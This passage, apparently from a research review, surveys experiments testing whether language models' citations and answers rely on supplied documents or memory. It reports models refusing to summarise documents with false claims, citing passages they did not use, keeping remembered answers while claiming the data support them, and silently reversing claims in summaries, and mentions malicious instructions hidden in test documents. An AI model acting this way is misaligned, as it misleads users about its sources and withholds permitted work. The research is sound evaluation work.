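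A required citation format can prevent a model from indicating that an answer came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt requires the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation or reply that it doesn't know. A model that remembers that Berlin is the capital of Germany must therefore cite a document or claim not to know. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the model should instead cite itself or omit the citation. *CiteEval* (2025) similarly provides a source number 0 for the model's memory, but only for facts that no supplied text supports. A remembered "Berlin" would still get an ordinary citation if one of the documents named the capital.

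### The planting test

If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text to the documents shouldn't change it as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. They used Natural Questions and proceeded in four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
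2. The researchers take a short phrase that the model cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again, with the altered passage among the five or added to them.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

When the phrase was planted in a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases. The figure was 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

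The paper's headline figure of 57% covers only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer, which were 63% to 70% of the total. As a share of all cases, it would be about 36% to 40%. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) also point out in *Cited but Unused* that this condition was designed to provoke unfaithful citations, so it can't be used to estimate how often they occur in normal use.

### Repeating the test with a control

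Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. From one of the model's own sentences, they planted the four consecutive words with the most characters. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. They appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still there.

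The original test had no run without the planted words, so it couldn't show how many of the new citations the planting had caused. Khan and Bhuyan added one and subtracted:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{not planted}).$$

In their main version, they planted the four words in a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited. The second term is then zero by design, because removing the words restores the original prompt exactly. With randomness switched off, the model repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that sentence.

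The attributable rates were 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three sets use Wikipedia, and their combined rate is 12.9%. That is closer to one citation in eight than the one in seven Khan and Bhuyan give. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan couldn't tell which difference lowered the rate.

All four rates are far below 57%. The models differ, but the citation format probably matters too. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original citation. Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence, so it could cite the altered passage only in place of the genuine one.

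Another version of the test shows why the control is necessary. Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence, and counted a passage if the new answer cited it anywhere. The rate was 100% without planting, because they had chosen passages that the model cited, and 79% to 90% with planting. Planting therefore lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points, though the raw rates alone could be mistaken for evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the words, the rates attributable to planting were 10.6% to 19.7%. Wallat and colleagues had looked for citations attached to the planted phrase, so this artefact doesn't explain their 55%.

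### Does training on correct answers help?

Developers now train search agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for each final answer that matches the reference. To test whether this training also improves citations, Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three agents that other researchers had trained from it. The table gives the attributable rates for the main version of the test.

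| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was significantly better than the base model on any of the four sets. R-Search was worse on all four, but significantly so only on RAGTruth. These results are unsurprising, because none of the three agents was rewarded for citing the passage it had used. The reward for two of them depended essentially on the final answer, and R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search.

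The design had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points, which is large relative to the base rates. A seven-point improvement would have halved the rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID and cut it by three-quarters on QAMPARI. It was impossible on RAGTruth, where the rate was already below seven points. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of 6.9 points to a deterioration of 4.2. The study therefore rules out a large improvement on the Wikipedia sets but not a modest one. On RAGTruth, which supplied about twice as many citations as the next largest set, the intervals allow an improvement of at most 0.7 points.

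The agents had also learned to search repeatedly, but in this test they received five fixed passages and had to answer at once. An agent that chooses its own searches might cite differently. Search-R1 also declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two models' rates are based on different sets of questions.

### What a moved citation shows

When a citation moves to a planted phrase, the model has matched words instead of checking which passage supports its statement. That doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read about Heath Ledger's role in the article both times and then cited a passage with similar wording. The test can also miss answers from memory. A model that remembered the role but checked the passages carefully would keep citing the article about Ledger and pass.

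Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading, in which the model cites the altered passage because it was told to answer from the passages and this one now contains words from the claim. They haven't checked by hand how often this reading fits. It doesn't fit the Ledger case well, because the planted fragment ends before naming the role.

Research on models' internal activity also suggests that citing and answering can rely on different processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a sentence containing the answer and once with an irrelevant sentence. They copied internal activity from one run into the other to find the parts of the model that affect whether it adds a citation. Much of the effect came from recognising that the same name, "Uganda", appeared in both the document and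 the question. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the most decisive factors. When they amplified the parts they had found by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations were restored, with hardly any effect on whether the answers were right. But they studied one small model with very short documents and didn't trace how it produced its answers, so the two processes may still overlap.

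To test whether models cite statements they remember, Abbas and colleagues changed a value, usually a year, throughout the supplied passages, and treated a statement as remembered if the model still gave the original value. In one case, they edited the passages about the Seljuk Empire to give the year 1866. The model wrote that the empire began in 1037, which is correct, and cited two of those passages. The four larger models they tested, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, gave citations for 89% to 100% of remembered statements and for 93% to 98% of statements that followed the edited passages. The presence of a citation is therefore almost no help in determining where a statement came from.

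Abbas and colleagues also tested whether a model trained to judge entailment could pick out the remembered statements. It scored between 0.45 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The entailment model missed contradictory numbers. The researchers had removed the original value from every passage, so no passage could support a remembered statement, and a reliable checker would have flagged the citation about the Seljuk Empire. They explain the low scores by saying that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it. That can't be the reason in this experiment, but it does apply to ordinary documents, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree and even a perfect checker would find nothing wrong.

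Automatic checkers aren't dependable even for citation correctness. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight of them with human judgements of whether cited evidence supports a statement. None scored close to the best on every dataset. One entailment model had the highest score on short claims, 0.90, but scored only 0.53 on a set of long answers.

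### Deleting passages

A more direct approach is to delete part of the document and see whether the model becomes less likely to give the same answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses deletion to find the sentences that caused a response, which may differ from the sentences that support it. For example, a sentence the model misreads can cause a wrong answer that nothing in the document supports.

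Their method removes random selections of sentences and measures how probable the original response $R$ remains each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

$$\log\frac{p_v}{1-p_v} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $p_v$ is the probability of $R$ given the sentences that remain. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score, and $b$ is a constant. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Later work has mostly tried to make such methods cheaper, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs of the model they need.

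The method works well when the text is the only possible source of the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in documents. The model had no memory of these instructions, and when it obeyed one, that instruction nearly always had the highest score.

An answer is harder to trace to the document when the model has also memorized the fact. As with George Harrison's age, the passage may get a low score either because the model didn't use it or because the model used it but could have answered without it.

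Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, produced this situation deliberately by training models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. After training, three of the four methods they tested, including ContextCite, generally gave lower scores to the supplied text. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, since a passage that supports the answer still supports it after training. But a model that has learned a passage's contents may be able to answer without it, and then a lower score correctly describes the effect of deleting the passage, though it doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant.

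They also mixed passages from the training documents with unfamiliar ones and adapted each method to distinguish the two. No method got more than about 52% right, compared with 50% for guessing. This test concerns only what the model had seen in training, not what it used.

Abbas and colleagues tested origin more directly, using the statements they had already sorted with their edits. ContextCite scored 0.51 at telling remembered statements from the others, which is no better than chance. Deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. The best methods averaged 0.79 by measuring how much the passages changed the model's predictions at the position of the disputed value.

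Even those methods mostly detect what a model has memorized rather than which source it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the statements, but it still followed the edited passage in 191 of these cases. Within that group, the score of Abbas and colleagues' method fell to 0.65. Because remembered statements were also uncommon, at 1% to 16% of those the researchers could classify, at most 45% of the statements the method flagged as remembered really were.

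Deletion can also mislead when a document states the same fact more than once. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave four models pages like this, with a fact appearing, for example, in a chart and in a sentence about it. When they masked the part marked as gold evidence, 76% to 94% of the models' correct answers stayed correct. When they masked every copy they had found, only 20% to 53% did. Masking only the gold evidence would have suggested that most of these answers didn't depend on it. Each model had only 25 to 32 such answers, but the effect was large in all four.

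ContextCite had a related problem on these pages. It divided the credit among the copies, so the gold evidence scored about a third of what it did when the fact appeared only once. Masking every copy shows whether an answer depends on the fact, but, as Yuan and colleagues note, it can't show which copy the model read.

### Looking for grounding inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. Some probes are trained to predict whether an answer is grounded or hallucinated. Researchers give the model a document, a question and a finished answer, record its internal states as it processes the answer, and train the probe on those states. High accuracy may seem to show that the states reflect whether the document supports the answer.

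Magata and Shimomura tested this in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* (ICML 2026) by taking the document away, much as one would test a benchmark. They trained probes in three conditions: with the answer alone, with the question and answer, and with the question, answer and document. On a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe scored 0.97 out of 1 when the model had all three. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the gain over an uninformative probe. If half the answers were hallucinated, for instance, an uninformative probe would score 0.5 and one that used only the answer would score about 0.88.

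Such a probe must be picking up something about the answers themselves, such as their wording. The effect was strongest on a set whose wrong answers Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote, where the probe did nearly as well with the answer alone as with everything together. It was much weaker on TruthfulQA, which people wrote. On the financial questions, the document still made a small difference, so that probe wasn't relying entirely on the answers.

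Even a probe that needs the document may detect only whether the document supports the answer. Its training labels record whether an answer agrees with the document, and an answer the model remembered can agree as well as one it read there. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses the internal states of a second model, which didn't write the answer. The method can therefore be used with any system, but the second model has access only to the text, so its internal states can't show how the first model arrived at its answer.

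## Do answers change when the evidence in the document is changed?

Editing a passage to support a different answer reveals more about where a model's answer came from than deleting the passage does, because after the edit the document and the model's memory lead to different answers. The changed year of birth in the George Harrison article is an example.

### Swapping names in the passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues automated this kind of edit, called entity substitution, in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). Their program finds questions whose answer is a name, date or number, then replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same type. In one example, it replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about the US declaring war on Germany in 1917. When asked who the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered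 "Germany".

They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share on which it still gives the original answer after the edit, and $p_s$ is the share on which it gives the substitute, the *memorisation ratio* is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

For a T5 model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on its training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers hadn't. The test therefore seems to have mostly detected what the model had memorised from the question set itself.

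The ratio leaves out every answer that is neither the original nor the substitute, so a low ratio doesn't prove that a model reads well. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these other answers and found that the model had made up 19 of them. For instance, when they edited a passage to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

Larger models relied more on memory. On questions that were in the training set, or whose answers were, the ratio rose from below 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Training also affected the ratio. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, another question set, for a model that received several passages per question during training. Longpre and colleagues reduced the ratio to 2.6% or less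 on every set by adding edited passages to the training data. Their model also became 4.4 points more accurate on ordinary news questions.

### False passages and newer models

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 chat models from 2024 or earlier on 4,900 questions with altered or invented passages. About 1,000 were multiple-choice school science questions, and for each, GPT-4o wrote several paragraphs supporting a wrong option. One passage explains that a branch floats on water because wood is magnetic. The prompt told models to use only the information in the passage.

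Without any passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these science questions correctly. With the false passages, it chose the option the passage supported only 47.5% of the time, while people did so 95% of the time on a sample. GPT-4o therefore failed to give the passage's answer on 52.5% of the questions, but it got only 3.7% wrong without a passage. So on at least 48.8% of the questions, it gave the true answer without the passage and failed to give the passage's answer with it.

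For another 2,400 questions, Ming and colleagues removed the evidence and told models to answer "unknown" if the passage didn't contain the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but it answered "unknown" only 62% of the time. Phi-3-medium, a small model from Microsoft, got 75.8% right with the original passages and 7.4% with the evidence removed. Accuracy on the original passages was therefore a poor guide to what a model would do when the passage had no answer.

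*Task Matters* tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, along with five small open ones. The researchers first asked each model about a fact in several ways to establish its answer from memory. They then supplied a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that flying boulders made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the absurd passage attributed them to an alien dance party.

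When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. The researchers describe this as the largest drop of any model, but their table shows a larger drop for Qwen2.5-14B, from 87.4% to 41.6%. Qwen scored 70.2% with plausible contradictions, so absurd edits made it look much less likely to follow a passage. Mistral-7B, however, did worse with plausible contradictions than with absurd ones, and when the researchers reworded its instructions, it did better with contradictory passages than with agreeing ones.

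GPT-5.2 also had trouble ignoring a passage. When told to answer only from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. So the same model that can stick to its memory when it should follow the text can also make the opposite mistake.

### Removing or reversing the evidence in a data file

Zhang and Li combine several edits of the same item to test individual correct answers as well as averages. The "document" in their study is a data file that records how active each gene is in each of many cells. The agents answer multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published biology studies.

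They made three kinds of edited file:

- In a *neutral* version, they shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the cells and donors. The data still support the original answer.
- In a *withdrawn* version, they removed the evidence, for example by deleting a gene or one of two groups of patients. The data no longer support any answer.
- In a *reversed* version, they made the data support another option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

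For each question, Zhang and Li chose a reference statistic in advance, such as which gene is most active in one type of cell compared with the others. They recalculated it on every edited file and accepted an edit only if the result changed as intended. A calculation therefore determines the correct response to each edit. The final check on the false science passages in *FaithEval*, by contrast, was only that they contained the words of the intended answer.

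The edits also had to be detectable only through the evidence itself. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file. Zhang and Li then ran every file, including the originals, through the same program, which removed such traces and stored summaries of the unedited data.

Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions could be settled by a single statistic. For four of those, the original data didn't support the benchmark's answer, which left 18 questions from 13 studies.

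### One question in four versions

One of the 18 questions asks which gene was used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the benchmark's answer is PECAM1. The reference statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells, and PECAM1 has the highest value in the original file.

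Six agents attempted the question, five of them three times and one of them once, which gives 16 runs on each version.

| Version | Edit | Option the data support | Answers in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 | 16 PECAM1 |
| Neutral | Cells and genes reordered, labels changed | PECAM1 | 16 PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | PECAM1 deleted | None | 16 PECAM1, 3 of them with a warning |
| Reversed | PECAM1 and PAX7 swap values | PAX7 | 11 PECAM1, 5 PAX7 |

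All 16 runs were correct on the original file, but only the three Claude Haiku 4.5 runs also responded correctly to both the withdrawn and the reversed versions. They warned that the data couldn't answer the question when PECAM1 was removed, and they switched to PAX7 in the reversed version. Two GPT-5.6-Terra runs also switched to PAX7, but they had answered PECAM1 without a warning when that gene was missing.

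This result depends on what counts as a warning. Each agent had to report whether the data supported its answer, partially supported it, didn't support it, or couldn't determine it. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it as "the only option left", but reported partial support, which doesn't count as a warning. If partial support counted, the two GPT-5.6-Terra runs would also pass, making five out of 16.

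### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Zhang and Li turn this test into a score. Let $E$ be the original file, $E_w$ the withdrawn version and $E_r$ the reversed one. Let $a(\cdot)$ be the agent's answer on a file, $c^*$ the benchmark's answer and $c'$ the option that the reversed data support. *Evidence-grounded accuracy* is

$$\Pr\big[a(E)=c^* \;\wedge\; \big(a(E_w)\neq a(E) \,\vee\, \text{warning on } E_w\big) \;\wedge\; a(E_r)=c'\big].$$

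A correct answer therefore counts only if the agent also responds to both edits. The neutral version shows how much answers vary for other reasons, though it isn't part of the formula. The Claude agents gave the same answer on the original and neutral files 98% of the time, exactly as often as when they ran twice on the original.

The table gives results for all 18 questions. Biomni, a biology agent run here on Claude Sonnet 5, was not tested separately without data.

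| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Warns when evidence is withdrawn | Follows reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% | 35% |
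| Biomni | 100% | – | 28% | 67% | 39% |

On average, the three Claude agents were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without it, and their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Subtracting the no-data score would attribute only 12 points to the data, but the agents may have been able to answer anywhere from 12% to 95% of the questions from it. Editing the files is much more informative because it tests whether answers that an agent could have given from memory still change when the data changes.

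Haiku had the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from cases where the evidence was removed and Haiku changed its answer without warning that anything was missing, which the formula accepts. Under a stricter version that requires a warning, every agent scores between 17% and 28%. More accurate agents tended to have lower evidence-grounded accuracy, but with only six agents, this could also be chance.

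Zhang and Li also sort the correct answers by how the same agent responded to the two edits:

| When evidence is withdrawn | When evidence is reversed | Interpretation | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes answer or warns | Follows the data | Derived from the data | Under half |
| Keeps answer, no warning | Follows the data | Chosen by elimination | About a fifth |
| Keeps answer, no warning | Keeps answer | Recalled | About a fifth |
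| Changes answer or warns | Keeps answer | Responds only to missing evidence | Part of the remainder |
| Either | Gives a third option or no answer | Other | Part of the remainder |

These interpretations are inferences from behaviour. In the PECAM1 example, the answers in the Opus runs count as recalled because they stayed the same throughout, although Opus described choosing the answer by elimination.

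### Hiding the gene names

An agent might ignore reversed evidence because it can't analyse the file well, or because it already has an answer in mind. To tell these explanations apart, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. They changed the names in the data, question, options and background, so the evidence was the same but the agent could no longer recall what each gene does. The table gives the averages for the three Claude agents.

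| | Real names | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Follows reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Warns when evidence is withdrawn | 34% | 44% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents could evidently carry out the analysis, since with names hidden they got 91% right and almost always followed the reversed data. With real names, something they associated with those names kept them from following the data. The two GPT models changed in the same way. One question remained easy without data because the models recognised the study from its description, but leaving that question out barely changed the result.

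If memory competes with the data, agents should follow reversed evidence less often on questions they can answer without data. Another comparison didn't show this. Across all 18 questions, agents followed reversed evidence in 62% of runs where they had been right without data and 57% of the others. The two groups contain different questions, though, so the experiment with hidden names is better evidence.

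### How scores and judges treat agents that follow the data

The benchmark marks every run against the original answer, as it would in normal use. When Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the Claude agents still received 77% of the available credit. When the researchers reversed the evidence, an agent got zero for following it and full marks for ignoring it.

They measure this with the probability that a run that follows the reversed data outscores one that doesn't, counting ties as half. A good evaluator would score near 1, but the benchmark scored 0.11. Its score was almost bound to be low because a run that follows the reversed data always gets zero, so at best it ties with a run that also gets zero by choosing some third option.

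The results for model judges are more informative, because a judge also reads a log of the agent's work and could notice that the answer doesn't match the data. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.12 as a judge and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.10, no better than the benchmark. In one case, Zhang and Li removed all the samples with deep tooth decay from a file and asked which gene becomes more active in deep decay. Three agents reported that the samples were missing, then gave the benchmark's answer from what they knew about the gene. The Opus judge gave each agent 7 out of 10.

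Telling the judges in their prompt that matching the reference wasn't enough, and that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer, raised their scores to 0.83 and 0.73. The Opus judge also cut its marks for the tooth decay answers to 3 out of 10, and its grades remained about as stable on neutral edits as before. Both judges still gave some credit for answers whose evidence was gone.

Giving the judge a new reference answer for each edited document might not be enough either. In *Task Matters*, GPT-4o rejected an answer that agreed with both the passage and the reference, because the passage recommended motor oil for toothache. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.90 among the annotators themselves.

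Adding the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" worked well when the evidence was withdrawn. The Claude agents never chose it on the original files, where their accuracy was 97%. They chose it in 57% of runs on the files with withdrawn evidence, which cut the credit for the original answer from 77% to 31%. On the reversed files, the credit fell only from 30% to 21%, which is appropriate because the reversed data do support an answer.

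Conversely, Zhang and Li found that a model can use the data and still get no credit. They studied four artificial genetics problems from the benchmark GeneBench-Pro, where a numerical answer must be close to the true value. In one, the model had to estimate how much the strength of a DNA loop differs between patients and a comparison group. Opus estimated 1.87, and after the researchers swapped the two groups it estimated −1.87. It had clearly used the data, but the true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so it got no credit on either version.

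They therefore also checked whether each answer changed in the way the edit required, even if the new answer was inaccurate. The Claude agents' answers changed that way 53% of the time. Repeated runs on the same data agreed only 47% of the time, so unstable analysis, rather than reliance on memory, probably explains many of the failures.

### Few questions and forced choices

Eighteen questions are too few for precise figures. Opus followed the reversed evidence in 59% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 80%. Results also varied widely between questions. The Claude agents never followed the reversed evidence on two of them, and on six they got full credit in every run after the evidence was removed. Each question had to be one that a single statistic could settle, so these questions may not represent the rest of the benchmark.

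Because the questions are multiple-choice, deleting PECAM1 removes the evidence for one option but leaves the evidence against the other three. An agent that uses the file to rule out those three genes and picks the fourth still fails the test unless it gives a warning. When names were hidden, agents often explained their choice this way. This process of elimination probably accounts for much of the gap between the 93% of runs that followed the reversed evidence and the evidence-grounded accuracy of 69%.

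An answer counts toward evidence-grounded accuracy only if it also follows the reversed evidence, which the Claude agents did in 61% of runs on the 18 questions. Their evidence-grounded accuracy could therefore rise from 41% to at most 61%, however generously one treats elimination.

The wording of a question can also make the expected response debatable. The PECAM1 question is which gene *was used* to identify the cells. Editing the file doesn't change which gene the original researchers used, so an agent that keeps answering PECAM1 may be answering the literal question correctly.

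Open-ended questions about text documents avoid the problem with elimination. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tested an agent that answers from text passages. In one example, the passages stated that Mara Lin founded the Cedar Museum and gave her birthplace, and the agent correctly answered that the founder was born in Bellhaven. After the researchers deleted the passage with her birthplace, the agent replied that the evidence identified the founder but not where she was born.

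The agent succeeded on 92% of edits that only paraphrased the text, and on an average of 69% across four kinds of edit that changed its meaning. Each kind of edit was scored separately. Requiring the right response to two edits of the same question would probably lower the score, so the 69% isn't comparable with evidence-grounded accuracy.

### Should a careful reader believe the edited document?

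Someone who reads that the US declared war on Taiwan in 1917 will suspect a mistake. Similarly, a model that answers "Germany" may have processed the passage accurately but not used its answer because the claim is implausible.

Answering from memory when the document says otherwise can look reasonable, as one case in Zhang and Li shows. The gene RHO carries the instructions for a light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells. The researchers edited a file so that RHO was most active in cone cells instead. Claude Sonnet 5 found the pattern, concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" from known biology, as many biologists would.

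Longpre and colleagues accept that a model may have good reason to doubt an absurd edit. When they replaced a date or number in the document with a name, their model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, go further and argue that a model should give the true answer whether or not the document is right. Their score averages a model's accuracy with true documents and its accuracy with false ones. A model that still says Harrison was 25 after his year of birth is edited does well by that standard, although it fails a test of whether it relies on the article. They found that models generally relied too much on false documents. When they told GPT-4o that a document might be wrong and had it weigh the document against its own knowledge, its accuracy was up to 24.2 points higher than when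 it simply received the document.

Zhang and Li reply that in most runs where the agent kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict between the data and known biology. That counts against the idea that the agents had weighed the evidence and rejected it. But agents reported that the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the reversed data. Most of the agents that kept their answer had therefore indicated some problem, even if they didn't explain it.

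They also reply that agents resisted edits that looked biologically ordinary. On seven questions, the edits changed only how common different types of cell were, and the agents followed 67% of these reversals, compared with 61% overall. The results for individual questions weaken this argument. Zhang and Li acknowledge that two of the seven questions allow another defensible analysis. On the other five, the Claude agents followed every reversal on four questions and none on the fifth, an average of 80%, compared with 58% on the 11 questions about gene activity.

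Agents may therefore follow ordinary-looking edits more readily, as the objection predicts, but five questions are too few to establish this. How strange an edit looks also doesn't fully explain whether agents follow it. They followed 81% of edits that moved a gene's activity to a different type of cell, including the RHO edit, but only 17% of edits that changed which genes respond to a disease or mutation, even though there is usually less settled knowledge about those responses for the data to contradict.

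The experiment with hidden names doesn't rule out the objection that agents may have been right to distrust the reversed data. When meaningless codes replace the gene names, the reversed data no longer contradict anything an agent knows, so a careful agent has no reason to distrust them. We would therefore expect the rise from 58% to 93% whether the agents had relied carelessly on memory or had been justifiably suspicious of the data.

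Zhang and Li's better point is that agents were suspicious only of data that contradicted the answer they expected. Some of that suspicion is sensible, since a surprising measurement is more likely to be an error than an expected one. But an agent that dismisses every surprising result can't learn from a data file that its expectation was wrong.

The objection is much weaker for the withdrawn versions. When a gene is missing from a file, there is no suspicious value to reject, and the agent only has to report that the data can't settle the question. The Claude agents did so in 35% of runs, and when they were given an "insufficient" option, they chose it in 57%. Their failures here are stronger evidence of a fault than their response to reversed data.

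Researchers can reduce the problem for reversed documents by telling the model which source to use. Ming and colleagues told models to use only the passage, and people had no difficulty answering as if wood were magnetic. Under that instruction, a model that doubts the passage should still answer from it, though it could reasonably add that the passage is wrong.

Another solution is to ask for a summary, which should report what a text claims even if the claim is false. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with what models believe. A summary that reported the claim still counted as faithful if it added a separate disclaimer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim faithfully 99% of the time when the claim matched its beliefs and 66.7% of the time when it didn't.

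Readers can see part of that gap. On documents with false health claims, social bias and similar material, Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused to write 46.6% of the summaries and reversed the claim without saying so in 1.3%. One version of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, silently reversed it in 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues count both responses as unfaithful, but someone who reads only a reversed summary can't tell that the document claimed the opposite.
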